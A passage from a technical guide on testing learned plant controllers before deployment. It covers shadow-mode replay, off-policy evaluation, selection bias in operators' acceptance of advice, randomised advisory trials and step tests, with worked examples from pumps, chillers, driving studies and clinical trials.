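The limit is about 0.618 for k = 2, so 0.7 is too high. The limit is 1 with a one-step delay and 2 with no delay. The controller would therefore work well in a simulator that left out one minute of the delay, and its shadow log would also look reasonable.

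Scoring the proposals with a model makes the result more misleading. Suppose engineers have a perfect model of the tank and use it to predict, from each state in the log, the level one minute after the new controller's action. The root-mean-square deviation over the twelve predictions is 1.4 cm, compared with 3.2 cm under the incumbent, so the unstable controller appears to more than halve the error. When it actually runs the tank, the deviation over those twelve minutes is 9.7 cm. Each prediction is correct, but it starts from a state that the incumbent has already corrected.

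The level swings at Yokkaichi, which the review of proposals had missed, were a fault of the same general kind.

### Scoring actions from logged data

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how a new policy would have performed from data collected under an old one, a problem they call off-policy evaluation. The best-known method is importance weighting:

estimated cost = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] · cᵢ

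Here n is the number of records, and π(a | x) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state x. In record i, the old policy chose action aᵢ in state xᵢ, and the plant incurred cost cᵢ. The fraction gives more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did.

Suppose the incumbent had run the pump at 80 percent speed in a random tenth of hours and at full speed otherwise, and the new controller always chooses 80 percent. Full-speed hours then get a weight of 0/0.9 = 0, and slow hours get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. In 1,000 hours of records, about 100 slow hours represent all 1,000, so the estimate is noisy, though unbiased.

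But the operators in the example never slowed the pump, so every record has a weight of zero. The formula then returns an estimated cost of zero, the best possible score, for a strategy that nobody has tried. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) explains that the log contains no information about the reward from actions the logging policy never chose. Importance weighting works only where the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, a condition called overlap.

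Off-policy evaluation is especially hard in plants because fixed rules always choose the same action in the same state. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) calls this deterministic logging and treats it as harder than ordinary lack of overlap, where the old policy at least varies among some actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gets around the problem for websites by using the randomness in what users click, which has no equivalent in a pump. Human operators do vary their settings, but often for reasons that also affect the cost, such as an exchanger that is already dirty.

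Several partial remedies exist:

- Engineers could randomise the incumbent's actions before the trial. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that when nothing is known about the new policy or the rewards, choosing all actions equally often minimises the worst-case error, but it adds that this can produce very noisy estimates and undesirable actions. On a website an undesirable action is a dull recommendation, whereas on a plant it might be a closed cooling valve. Small random changes around normal settings are safer, but they say little about a setting far away.
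- A fixed rule creates a useful comparison near its own threshold. If the second pump starts whenever load exceeds 70 percent, hours at 69 and 71 percent are nearly alike except for the second pump. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* builds its method on such cases, which can compare one pump with two but not a pump speed that the rule never uses.
- *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) assumes that outcomes change smoothly with conditions, and calculates a range instead of a single figure. Suppose operators had slowed the pump only when the river was below 8 °C, and hourly cost can change by at most €0.20 per degree. At 20 °C the range extends €2.40 either way, about as much as the whole electricity saving of €2.44 an hour. Slime may also start to grow at a particular temperature, and the assumption would then be wrong.
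- Engineers can drop or cap the troublesome weights. *DOLCE* (2025) warns that this usually changes the question, because the estimate then covers only the situations that the data support. For a strategy that contradicts engineering practice, the unsupported situations are the ones in dispute.

Decisions at a plant also affect one another. The formula treats each record as a separate event, so it counts the cost of an hour of slow pumping but ignores the silt left behind. Statisticians evaluate a sequence of actions by multiplying the weights along it. If the old policy had a one in ten chance of picking the new policy's action at each step, all twelve five-minute decisions in an hour would match on average once in 10¹² hours of records.

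### The controller's own model as judge

Without overlap, the usual way to score a shadow run is to use a model to predict what would have happened had the controller acted. Often the model and the scoring objective are both the controller's own, in which case the predicted saving leaves out ΔO, the change in omitted cost.

Even the estimate of ΔM, the change in measured cost, is biased. Suppose a controller compares 100 candidate settings that would all use 50 kW, and its model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 kW. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 2.5 kW too low on average, and since the controller picks that setting, the log will show a 5 percent saving that doesn't exist. Estimating ΔM with a second model, fitted to different data, removes much of this bias, but the second model has the same gaps in overlap.

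Wu, Cao and Cao (2025), in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, describe a controller for a rotating drum at a cigarette factory, in which steam and water warm and moisten tobacco for five to eight minutes. The controller learns a model of the drum from data, updates the model as new data arrive, and chooses the actions with the best predicted result. They tested it in a shadow run over old records, which they call "advisor mode", although no operator received its advice.

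At each step, the software gives the controller the recorded state of the drum. The controller proposes an action within 10 percent of the one the factory took (or within 1 percent of the variable's full range, if that is larger), and its own model predicts the next state. The software then moves to the next recorded state, whatever the model predicted.

The researchers did this for 16 batches that they had not used for initial training, and compared the results using the process capability index:

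Cpk = min( (USL − μ) / 3σ, (μ − LSL) / 3σ )

USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits, μ is the average of the quality variable, and σ is its standard deviation. A Cpk above 1.33 is a common benchmark for a capable process. In the factory's records, the median Cpk for outgoing tobacco moisture was well below 1. The predicted Cpk under the new controller was clearly higher for moisture and for both temperatures the factory tracks.

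The comparison favours the controller because it sets predicted values against measured ones, and each prediction leaves out whatever disturbance came next. If these disturbances account for a fifth of the measured variance, leaving them out raises Cpk by about 12 percent with no change in control. A fairer test would use the same model to predict the results of the factory's actions, then compare the two sets of predictions.

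The resets cause the same difficulty as in the tank. At every step, the model predicts a correction from the controller's action, but the next recorded state does not reflect that correction. If the replay uses the records' one-second interval, the controller's 15-step horizon also covers only 15 seconds of a process that takes minutes. Wu and colleagues chose Cpk because there is no closed-loop path to score, but Cpk calculated from a predicted series has the same weakness.

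In the published settings, the optimiser's weights cover all seven inputs of the model, including the moisture of the incoming tobacco, a disturbance that the factory measures but doesn't control at the drum. If the optimiser could adjust this moisture, part of the predicted improvement came from a change that nobody could make. The penalty for changing the inputs quickly was zero, and in the plotted example the controller adjusts a steam and water valve more often than the factory did. Valve wear is therefore a plausible omitted cost. The replay is useful here because the extra movements are visible in the controller's proposals.

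The study supports the claim that the controller runs on real production data and that its proposals move the predicted quality towards the targets. That is a reasonable basis for a cautious next stage, but it does not show whether actual quality would improve, or by how much. The 10 percent limit makes the model's predictions more believable by keeping them close to familiar operation, but it would also exclude a strategy as unusual as slowing the pump by a fifth.

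### Measured gaps in driving and robotics

None of the plant studies described so far evaluates the same controller in both shadow mode and closed loop under matched conditions. Researchers working on self-driving cars and robots have made such comparisons, because they can replay a human's recorded drive and then let the model drive the same road in a simulator.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models on 269 turns from three simulators built from real driving data. The models' plans from recorded camera frames succeeded in 86 to 95 percent of turns. When the same models drove the simulated car, they passed only 9 to 68 percent, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the closed-loop pass rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 percent in the simulators, so simulator faults explain little of the gap.

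Gao and colleagues then rotated and shifted the car to find out what went wrong. They tested three of their models on turns that the models normally passed, rotating the car by four degrees at the entrance to the junction. When the rotation was in the direction each model was sensitive to, the models failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. On failed turns, rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error rescued about half, while the same rotation in a random direction rescued almost none. The models could plan a turn from a human driver's position but often could not recover from a small error of their own, and replaying human drives had never tested recovery.

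Better open-loop scores do not always lead to better closed-loop performance. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested programs that predict where other vehicles will go, first on recorded traffic (open loop) and then inside a simulated car in 50 scenes (closed loop). A model with 86 percent fewer parameters than its full-size version ranked fifth on recorded traffic but produced the best driving score with the more sophisticated of two planners, 0.850 compared with 0.818 for the full-size version. With the simpler planner, a predictor that ignored the road and surrounding traffic tied with the best learned ones.

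Fifty scenes are too few to separate models this close, because a collision in one scene is a collision rate of 2 percent. The loop was also only partly closed, since the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. The exact ranking is less reliable than the finding that a large difference in open-loop accuracy may make no difference to driving.

Replay did better in a robotics study. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, compared six programs that estimate the position of a simulated wheeled robot, under 24 sensing conditions. They ranked the programs by accuracy on a recorded path, where new measurements kept arriving as in shadow mode, and then by how well the robot followed its path using each one. The rank correlation was 0.923, where 1 would be an identical order. Choosing a program by its replay accuracy gave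 the wrong one in 5 of the 24 conditions and added an average of 5 mm to the tracking error over all 24. When the programs had to predict 80 steps ahead without measurements, the correlation fell to 0.32, and the choice was wrong in every condition.

So replay with live measurements can be much more informative than a long unaided prediction. However, the result depended on the controller: with a different path-following controller, the correlation for replay was 0.853 and the wrong picks rose to 18 of 24. The task also suits replay because each estimate can be scored against the true position on the recorded path, whereas a log does not record what would have happened after an action that nobody took.

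Raghavan and Singh also found that errors of the same average size can do very different amounts of damage. Five kinds of position error, each with a root-mean-square size of 0.30 m, produced tracking errors from 0.25 m to 0.64 m. A rapidly alternating error did the least harm, and a persistent displacement did the most. In a plant, a thermometer that always reads half a degree high may likewise do more harm than one that fluctuates by half a degree. A shadow report that gives only an average error would not distinguish them.

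*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), concludes that similarity to recorded drives is limited evidence of safe driving, partly because it often fails to measure recovery from a policy's own mistakes. The same reasoning applies to a plant, but the driving percentages do not transfer. A car in a junction has a second or two to correct its heading, while a supervisory controller usually has minutes, and the regulatory loops below it absorb many small errors. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect on straight roads, where a drifting car tends to steer back. Their four best models passed 33 to 56 percent of turns on one benchmark, but 87 to 91 percent of equally long straight stretches on the same benchmark. A well-damped temperature loop at steady load resembles the straight road, while a sudden load change or a tank with a long delay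 is closer to the junction.

The models are also trained differently. Many driving models learn by imitating people, so they get little training on the results of their own mistakes. A plant controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator has learned from the results of its own actions, which should reduce the gap to the extent that the simulator is accurate. But driving models are trained to stay close to human behaviour, whereas a novel plant strategy saves money by running the plant under conditions that the incumbent doesn't use, so the mismatch is part of the strategy. None of these driving and robotics studies ran long enough to provide evidence about wear.

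### The case for a cheap filter

Shadow mode gives good estimates when the new controller would keep the system near the logged states. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) provides an example from robot arms. The researchers calculated a single gain that scales the actions of an already trained policy, first by running the policy over recorded demonstrations without moving a robot, then from five closed-loop runs per task. The two values differed by at most 0.05 and gave about the same success rate. However, the policy had learned to copy those demonstrations, so the states it reached were probably close to the recorded ones. A single average is also easier to estimate than the stability of a loop.

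Shadow mode is useful for screening controllers even if it can't predict savings. Only one controller can run a plant at a time, but a dozen can run in shadow on the same live data. If a live trial takes a month and shadow mode rules out four of ten candidates for mishandling missing readings or breaking action limits, the plant avoids four months of trials that had no prospect of success. These rejections are reliable because a controller that proposes a forbidden valve position in shadow would very likely do so in operation, but a pass is much weaker evidence that a controller will work.

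After the learned controller takes over, the old rule-based controller can run in shadow mode as the fallback, so that engineers notice before anyone needs it if a replaced sensor or a renamed signal has broken it. Its integral terms then need the same resetting as the learned controller's did, or it may open a valve by an extra 24 percent when it takes control.

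## Advisory mode: operators decide which recommendations to follow

In advisory mode, unlike in shadow mode, the new strategy can affect the plant, but an operator checks each recommendation first. This check limits the risk. It also lets operators choose which parts of the strategy to try and under what conditions, so the results depend on their choices as well as on the controller.

At the hypothetical river-water plant, the 10:00 recommendation is to slow the pump from full speed to 80 percent, for an expected saving of 24 kW. An operator might accept or reject it. A more cautious operator might choose 90 percent instead, where the pump draws about 36 kW and the plant gets a little over half the saving. Another might wait until a batch finishes at 11:00, when the advice is an hour old and the river may have warmed. The software logs the plant's state, the recommendation, the operator's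 chosen setting, any reason given, and the resulting cost.

Advisory mode works best when decisions are few and slow. During the advisory stage at ENEOS Materials, which lasted six months by one account, operators had two valves to set. The chilled-water controller of Luo and colleagues produces twelve values every five minutes, or 3,456 a day, which is more than anyone can consider. Google's data-centre operators, who carried out recommendations by hand, reported that this took too much effort. Engineers can show operators only the larger changes, but the trial then tests a coarser strategy than the controller would follow by itself.

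Acceptance rates from industrial plants are hard to find. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, a newsletter article by itotinsider, reports that most operators overrode the live proposals that advanced process control began to make in the mid-1980s, and that trust grew as the models performed well, but it gives no figures. In retail, *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71 percent of the time.

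### Why accepted advice looks good

The obvious way to evaluate an advisory log is to compare the cost after accepted recommendations with the cost after rejected ones. This can produce a large saving from advice that does nothing. Suppose the controller makes 100 recommendations, 60 in calm conditions, when the cost is always 10, and 40 during disturbances, when it is always 30. Following the advice has no effect on cost. Operators accept most advice when the plant is calm and rely on their own judgement when it isn't:

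| | Calm (cost 10) | Disturbed (cost 30) | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 54 | 8 | 12.6 |
| Rejected | 6 | 32 | 26.8 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 18.0 |

Before rounding, the averages differ by 14.3, so the advice appears to cut costs by more than half. Statisticians call this selection bias, and it can also make advice look harmful. If operators followed the advice mainly during disturbances, accepting 32 of the recommendations made then and 6 of those made in calm conditions, the same useless advice would appear to raise costs by 14.3.

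If the log records the conditions, engineers can compare accepted and rejected advice under the same conditions. Both cost 10 in calm conditions and 30 in disturbed ones, so the comparison shows no saving. But operators also respond to things that no sensor records, such as a change in the sound of a pump or a phone call from the boiler house.

The classic measured case comes from medicine. The Coronary Drug Project gave men who had survived a heart attack one of several drugs or a placebo, and in 1980 its researchers compared patients who took at least 80 percent of their pills with those who took fewer. James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the percentages who died within five years:

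| | Took at least 80 percent | Took less | Whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clofibrate (a drug) | 15.0 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| Placebo | 15.1 | 28.2 | 19.4 |

Patients who took their pills faithfully survived more often than those who didn't, and the gap was even larger in the placebo row than in the clofibrate row. A placebo has no active ingredient, so the faithful patients must have differed from the others in some way that helped them survive. The clofibrate row alone therefore can't show that the drug saves lives when patients take it. The researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial, and the gap hardly changed.

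Many statisticians took this as proof that no adjustment can make such a comparison valid. Murray and Hernán (2018) disagree in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*. Their earlier reanalysis also adjusted for events during the trial, such as new illnesses and changes in other medication, and the placebo gap fell from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0). Their 2018 estimates range from −0.7 to 4.5 points, but most of the intervals are wide enough to include a gap of 10. The earlier result is therefore stronger evidence that the adjustment worked.

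For plant engineers, the lesson of the reanalysis is that the log needs to record plant conditions at every recommendation, not just at the start of the trial, because an operator's willingness to follow advice changes with those conditions from hour to hour. Sensors make this easier than it was for the doctors, who saw each patient every four months.

### The strangest advice goes untested

Operators tend to reject the advice that looks most wrong to them, which is often the advice the trial was meant to test. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 recommendations stay within normal practice and 50 involve the disputed slow pump. If operators accept 90 percent of the ordinary recommendations and two of the others, the overall acceptance rate is about 86 percent. A report could then truthfully describe a successful trial with high acceptance, even though the slow pump ran only twice.

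More time may not help. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan, in which a person sees how good a machine's judgement was only after choosing to act. Even a perfectly rational person can keep overruling the machine indefinitely, because they never get data from the cases that would change their mind. Operators who never slow the pump may be right about the silt, but they likewise can't learn from experience whether they are.

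### Half-followed advice is a third strategy

A controller often plans a sequence of actions that only makes sense as a whole. Suppose the learned controller recommends running the river pump at 80 percent for 22 hours a day and at full speed for the other two, to flush out silt. If the flush keeps the exchanger as clean as before, the plant saves about €19,600 a year. The operators accept the slow running, which saves electricity, but reject the flush, which seems to waste it. Skipping the flush raises the electricity saving to €21,400, but if the exchanger then needs cleaning every four months, the plant loses €8,600 a year overall. The controller never recommended slow pumping without the flush, and the operators would not have chosen it had they foreseen the fouling. Yet the log records slow pumping on the controller's advice, followed by a dirty exchanger.

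Grand-Clément and Pauphilet write the strategy that the plant actually gets as a mixture:

π_eff = θ·π_alg + (1 − θ)·π_base

Here π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is what people do without advice, and θ is the share of recommendations they follow. It seems natural to expect that the result lies somewhere between the two policies, but it need not. In the paper's small example, the algorithm directs people to a state they normally avoid, where it knows the right next move and they don't. With the paper's settings, the return R (higher is better) is

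R(θ) = 0.5 + θ·(θ − 0.95)

Ignoring the advice gives 0.5, following half of it gives 0.275, and following all of it gives 0.55. People have to follow more than 95 percent of the advice to do better than they would by ignoring it.

When the unfamiliar state carries a reward instead of a penalty, following half the recommendations gives 0.775, better than either policy alone. A 50 percent acceptance rate can therefore accompany a good or a terrible result, and neither result would predict how the controller performs when it runs the plant by itself.

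One remedy is to present linked actions as a single recommendation, so operators accept the slow running and the flush together or reject both. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest computing the advice for the rate at which people actually follow it. This is sensible if the system will remain advisory, but if the goal is to move to direct control, the trial would test a different policy from the one intended for that stage.

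### Randomising what operators see

Engineers can avoid most of the selection bias by showing operators the advice only during randomly chosen periods. The controller still computes a recommendation every time, and the software logs it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call the periods when the advice is hidden "silent deployment". This is a form of shadow mode, and the log shows how often operators take the recommended action without having seen the recommendation.

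The safest comparison is by assignment, between all the periods with advice on display and all the periods without it, whatever the operators did:

effect of showing advice = Ȳ_shown − Ȳ_hidden

Ȳ is the average cost in each group. Medical researchers call this comparison an intention-to-treat analysis. In the 100-recommendation example, both groups would average 18, apart from chance variation, and the false saving would disappear.

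This difference measures the value of the advisory system with these particular operators. To estimate the effect of following the advice, engineers divide it by the difference in acceptance:

effect of following advice = (Ȳ_shown − Ȳ_hidden) / (Ā_shown − Ā_hidden)

Ā is the share of periods in which the operator chose the recommended setting, whether or not the screen showed it. Suppose each shift has one recommendation. Operators choose the recommended setting in 62 percent of shifts with advice and 20 percent of shifts without it, and the average cost per shift is 17.16 with advice and 18.00 without. The advice changed what operators did in 62 − 20 = 42 percent of shifts and lowered the average cost by 0.84, so following it saved an average of 0.84/0.42 = 2 in each shift where it changed the operator's choice.

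The same division puts the clofibrate result in proportion. Deaths differed by 1.2 percentage points between the two groups as assigned. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that 33.5 percent of the clofibrate group took less than 80 percent of their medication, so 66.5 percent took at least that much. The estimate is 1.2/0.665, or 1.8 points, compared with the misleading 9.6 points between faithful and unfaithful clofibrate takers. (It ignores any effect on patients who took, say, half their pills, and the original 1.2 points could easily be chance.)

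The method comes from instrumental variables in economics, on which *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) also draws. An instrument is something that changes people's behaviour but has no other connection with the outcome. *Mind the Gap* (2023) points out that a recommendation can serve as an instrument if it is truly random, but not if a model computes it from the case at hand. A plant controller's advice depends on the state of the plant, so the trial has to randomize whether operators see the advice.

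Several assumptions have to hold:

- Chance alone decides when the advice appears. If a supervisor turns the screen off on difficult nights, the comparison again sets calm periods against disturbed ones.
- The display affects cost only by changing whether operators choose the recommended setting. This fails if the screen draws their attention to the exchanger and they find a stuck valve. It also fails if engineers count a pump at 90 percent as a rejection, because the formula then credits its saving to the accepted advice. They can use the average reduction in speed in place of Ā, if they are willing to assume that each percentage point of speed has the same effect.
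- Nobody avoids a setting because the controller recommended it. An operator who would have slowed the pump anyway, but refuses when a computer suggests it, breaks this assumption.
- The display in one period does not affect the cost in another. Silt left by the day shift violates this, and alternating trials face the same problem.

The display also has to change behaviour by a useful amount, and it may change it less than the acceptance rate suggests. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in randomly chosen hearings. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of hearings where it was visible and 69.9 percent where it was hidden. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 points (standard error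 2.0), and it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Dividing a difference in outcomes by 0.056 would multiply its random error by about 18, so such a trial would need more than 300 times as many cases to be as precise as one in which everybody follows their assignment.

Even with much better acceptance, a plant can need years to detect a difference in costs. In the example with 42 percent, costs have a standard deviation of about 9.8 because calm and disturbed shifts differ so much. An 80 percent chance of detecting the 0.84 difference at the usual 5 percent level takes about 2,100 shifts in each group, or nearly four years at three shifts a day. If engineers sort the shifts into calm and disturbed first, and costs vary by a standard deviation of only 2 within each kind, two months are enough. They have to sort by the state of the plant at the start of the shift, since the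 advice might cause or prevent a disturbance.

Even a precise estimate covers only cases where operators would follow the advice if they saw it and would have acted differently without it. If they reject every recommendation to run the pump slowly, the formula cannot estimate the effect of slow pumping. Ben-Michael and colleagues do calculate a range for how well their algorithm would have decided alone, and for two of the three outcomes it would have made more errors than the judge. The range is informative partly because each outcome is a yes or a no, whereas the losses from a plant strategy that operators refuse to try have no such natural limit.

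### Operators change while the trial runs

As operators get used to advice, some accept it without thinking, some tire of alerts and stop reading them, and some learn when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They split the effect of permanent advice into an immediate effect, which occurs when people first see it, and a habituation effect, which builds up with use. The two can have opposite signs, so reporting only their sum may hide a benefit that is wearing off.

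Showing advice in a random half of cases can bias the estimate of its effect. Suppose operators choose the recommended setting 50 percent of the time without advice, 60 percent when they first see advice, and 80 percent once they are used to always having it. Under Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing reliance, operators who see advice half the time become only half as used to it, so they follow it about 70 percent of the time when it is shown. The estimated effect is a 20-point increase in agreement, but permanent advice would raise agreement by 30 points.

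Their proposed design gives some people advice throughout and some none, while others start or stop at staggered times. The staggered stops can show whether people who lose advice decide worse than if they had never had it, which matters on a plant where the operators are also the fallback. But the design needs at least two decision-makers for each time period, so a plant with five shift teams could cover only two periods. The teams also share one plant. Smaller sites may have to settle for randomising whole shifts or days and monitoring whether operators' acceptance of recommendations drifts during the trial.

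What a trial measures matters as much as how it is designed. A Kenyan clinic chain tested a tool that reads clinicians' notes and flags possible mistakes. TIME reports that in a first study, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In a later trial that randomised 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients, the clinicians chose which suggestions to adopt and patients never saw the tool, according to epocrates. A panel of six doctors judged that clinicians with the tool produced better diagnoses and treatment plans, but the study found no evidence that patients did better, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. The trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Similarly, if a plant only asked engineers to rate the operators' settings, it could miss a lack of improvement in energy use, product quality and the state of the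 equipment.

### What a rejection can reveal

An operator may have rejected the advice because of a drawback that the objective leaves out. Similarly, *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* says that shops let managers override automatic orders because managers have private knowledge that the algorithm can't take into account.

Another retail study found evidence of such a cost in managers' overrides. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 item-store combinations and found that managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. The pattern suggested that they were allowing for two things the software ignored, one of which was the cost of handling goods inside the store, an omitted cost in the terms used for plants.

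Overrides can also be mistakes. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment, they reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, although they raised it for products with growing sales, where the software had little history to learn from. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite warehouse workers at Alibaba, who sometimes packed orders in smaller boxes than the software recommended because it didn't account for goods that fold. At other times they chose larger boxes, possibly to save themselves effort. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly when making decisions. This is a demanding comparison, since nobody knows beforehand which of the two is better, but it gives reason to doubt that a veto automatically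 combines the strengths of both.

Engineers therefore need the reason for each rejection as well as the number. A short list on the screen, with space for a comment, takes an operator a few seconds:

| Reason given | Possible meaning | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This will foul the exchanger" | An omitted cost | Measure heat transfer at the disputed speed |
| "That level reading is wrong" | A faulty sensor | Compare it with a second instrument |
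| "We change product at noon" | A missing input | Give the controller the schedule |
| "No time" | Too many recommendations | Show fewer |
| "We never run it like that" | Habit, or knowledge that is hard to put into words | Ask what would go wrong, and how soon |

A rejection can also provide a rough figure for the omitted cost. Operators who reject the slow pump because of cost must believe that the extra fouling costs more than the €21,400 a year it saves in electricity. At €15,000 per cleaning, they are predicting that the exchanger will need cleaning more often than about every five months. If they are right and deposits build up at a steady rate, as in the earlier calculation, heat transfer should fall by more than 3.7 percent in four weeks of slow pumping.

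Engineers should measure that loss before they change the objective. If they penalise every recommendation that operators reject, retraining will move the controller back towards existing practice, as it can at the review stage. The acceptance rate will then rise whether operators had rejected recommendations to protect the exchanger or only out of habit.

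## Step tests: moving one setting and watching the response

Operators who refuse to slow the river pump for a month may agree to slow it for an hour. In a step test, engineers move one disputed setting by a known amount, hold it there and measure what changes. They choose when to move it, so the result doesn't depend on when operators were willing to accept advice.

Chemical plants and refineries have run such tests for decades, mostly to prepare for model predictive control, a method that uses a model of the plant to predict the results of possible moves and recalculates the best ones at every interval. The usual procedure is:

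1. Steady the plant, with constant production and no product change due, and record how much the measurements fluctuate by themselves.
2. Move one setting and leave the others alone.
3. Hold it while the measurements respond.
4. Move it back and record again. If the measurements don't return, something else probably changed during the test.
5. Repeat in the opposite direction. Control Station's *What Are the Pros and Cons of the Step Test?* points out that heating and cooling, for example, can follow quite different curves.

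Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, collected typical figures for step tests from vendors. Engineers step each setting 8 to 15 times, and the response should be at least six times as large as the noise. After a short pre-test to find how long the plant takes to settle, the test runs day and night for 5 to 15 days. Zhu (2002), in *New Developments in Industrial MPC Identification*, gives 15 to 20 days for a large unit such as a crude oil distillation unit.

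Some holds can end before the plant settles. In *MPC*, Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou recommend holds from 10 to 125 percent of the settling time, averaging about a third of it. They choose steps large enough to move a sticking valve but small enough to keep the plant within its limits and its response roughly proportional to the step. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026) uses steps of 0.5 and 1 percent, up and down, in a simulated cement plant. Tests on real plants often need larger steps because real instruments are noisier.

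### Reading a response curve

Engineers usually summarise the response with three numbers, by fitting this formula to the record:

y(t) = y₀ + K·Δu·(1 − e^(−(t − L)/τ)) for t > L

Here y is the measurement, y₀ is its value before the step, Δu is the size of the step and t is the time since the step. The gain K is the final change in y per unit of change in the setting. The dead time L is the delay before y starts to move. The time constant τ is the time y then takes to cover 63 percent of its final change; after three time constants, it has covered 95 percent. The formula can also describe fast processes. *Detachment control in KSTAR with Tungsten divertor* (2025) fits it to 1.5-second steps in the nitrogen supply of a fusion device.

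Suppose river water enters the plant's heat exchanger at 14 °C and leaves at 23 °C. At 10:00 engineers slow the pump from 100 to 90 percent. The product still gives up the same amount of heat, but to a tenth less water, so the water eventually leaves at 24 °C.

| Time | Water leaving the exchanger (°C) |
| --- | --- |
| 10:00 to 10:02 | 23.00 |
| 10:04 | 23.28 |
| 10:08 | 23.63 |
| 10:20 | 23.95 |
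| 10:40 | 24.00 |

The gain is 1.0 °C divided by −10 percentage points, or −0.1 °C per point of pump speed. The time constant τ and dead time L come from the moments when the response has covered 28 and 63 percent of its final change. These occur at L + τ/3 and L + τ, so τ is 1.5 times the gap between them. Here, τ is 1.5 × (8 − 4) = 6 minutes, and L is 8 − 6 = 2 minutes. *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) calls such values "apparent". The term is apt because several small lags in a row can look like a delay even if the plant has no true dead time.

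If the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 °C, the one-degree response is 6.7 times the noise and just meets the vendors' rule. A pump step half as large would not meet it.

### Repeated steps and irregular ones

The river might warm by half a degree during a single step, and engineers could mistake that for an effect of the pump. Repeating the step and averaging the results reduces the error from such coincidences. If the errors are independent, averaging n steps makes the error √n times smaller, so twelve steps reduce it by a factor of about 3.5. Zhu gives an equivalent rule, that quadrupling the test time or doubling the step size halves the error.

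Averaging doesn't help if the steps coincide with a regular cycle in the plant. An engineer who slows the pump every noon and restores it every midnight will measure the difference between day and night along with the effect of the pump. In a pseudo-random test, software switches the setting between two levels at irregular times that aren't systematically related to weather or shift changes. The time between switches varies, so the test shows both fast responses and slower ones that need a longer hold to appear.

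### Steps with other control loops active

Engineers rarely switch off all of a plant's feedback loops for a test, and an active loop changes the measured response to a step. Darby and colleagues plot the level in a tank after the same kind of step with and without its level controller. The level keeps climbing without the controller but stays within about a tenth of that range with it. The effect appears instead in the position of the valve that the controller adjusts. Similarly, in the simulated reactor of *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026), a change in cooling-water temperature shows up mainly in the position of the cooling valve, so engineers have to record the valve position as well.

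Switching the control loops off for a step test can be worse than leaving them on. Zhu describes a distillation column with a tray temperature that should stay within a 6 °C band. In a 55-hour test with the temperature loop off, the temperature varied by about 20 °C and the column flooded. A second test left the loop on and moved its setpoint. The temperature stayed within 7 °C, and the resulting model worked well in the new controller.

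When a learned controller sends setpoints to conventional loops, the relevant response is also the one measured with those loops active. That response reflects both the plant and its loops, so retuning a loop can make the result obsolete. Qin and Badgwell report that vendors forbid retuning during a test for this reason.

### Splitting a strategy into claims

"Colder condenser water saves energy" is hard to argue about as a whole, but it contains two claims that a step can check separately: the cooling towers will use more power, and the chillers will save more than that. Suppose engineers lower the condenser-water setpoint of a hypothetical plant twice on a mild afternoon, with the cooling load steady:

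| Setpoint step | Tower fans | Chillers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 to 24 °C | +12 kW | −30 kW | −18 kW |
| 24 to 22 °C | +28 kW | −26 kW | +2 kW |

Both claims hold for the first two degrees, but then the saving runs out because the fans have to work much harder for each further degree. It might run out sooner on a humid day. A cooling tower can't cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach in that air, so the fans could speed up with almost no gain for the chillers. The claim therefore needs testing in more than one kind of weather.

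Luo and colleagues supported their version of this claim by comparing moments in ordinary operating data when the weather, load, supply temperature and number of chillers running were similar. This is useful evidence, but only a few moments qualified, and they could have differed in some other way. Step tests done within one afternoon leave fewer alternative explanations.

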